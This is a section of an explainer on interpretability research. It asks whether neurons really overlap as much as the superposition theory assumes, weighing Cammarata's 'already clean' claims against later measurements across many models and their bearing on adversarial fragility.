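### Do real neurons overlap as much as the theory assumes?

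The superposition explanation became popular partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, seemed interpretable, which Cammarata blamed on the network's design and weak interpretability tools. In a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

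One of the best-known polysemantic neurons responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata found that it detected a V shape common to both. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

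Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if we count positive and negative activations separately. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. When they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons at each token in the parts of a language model they tested, the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%.

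That measurement came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold. That increase matters for interference, which depends on how many features are active together rather than on the share of neurons they use.

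If most neurons have one main job, there is less reason to think that mixed neurons cause most adversarial vulnerability. Overlap could still matter, because a neuron's main job describes its behaviour on ordinary data. The target feature in the worked example also has one job, and its offset hides the interference until an attacker adds up 99 small effects. To rule out this kind of fragility, we would have to measure the weak responses that descriptions of a neuron's main job leave out.

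Features may also overlap outside the neurons. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 represents ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions, and that Llama 3 8B represents more than 128,000 tokens in 4,096. The class or token directions can't all be at right angles to one another, even if every neuron in the earlier layers represents a single feature.

Comparing the original and improved versions of InceptionV1 would be a more direct test, because they differ in how interpretable their neurons are but not in size or training data. If mixed neurons cause fragility, the improved version should keep more of its accuracy under attack than the original. If it doesn't, fragile patterns in the data would be a more likely cause. No one appears to have published this comparison.
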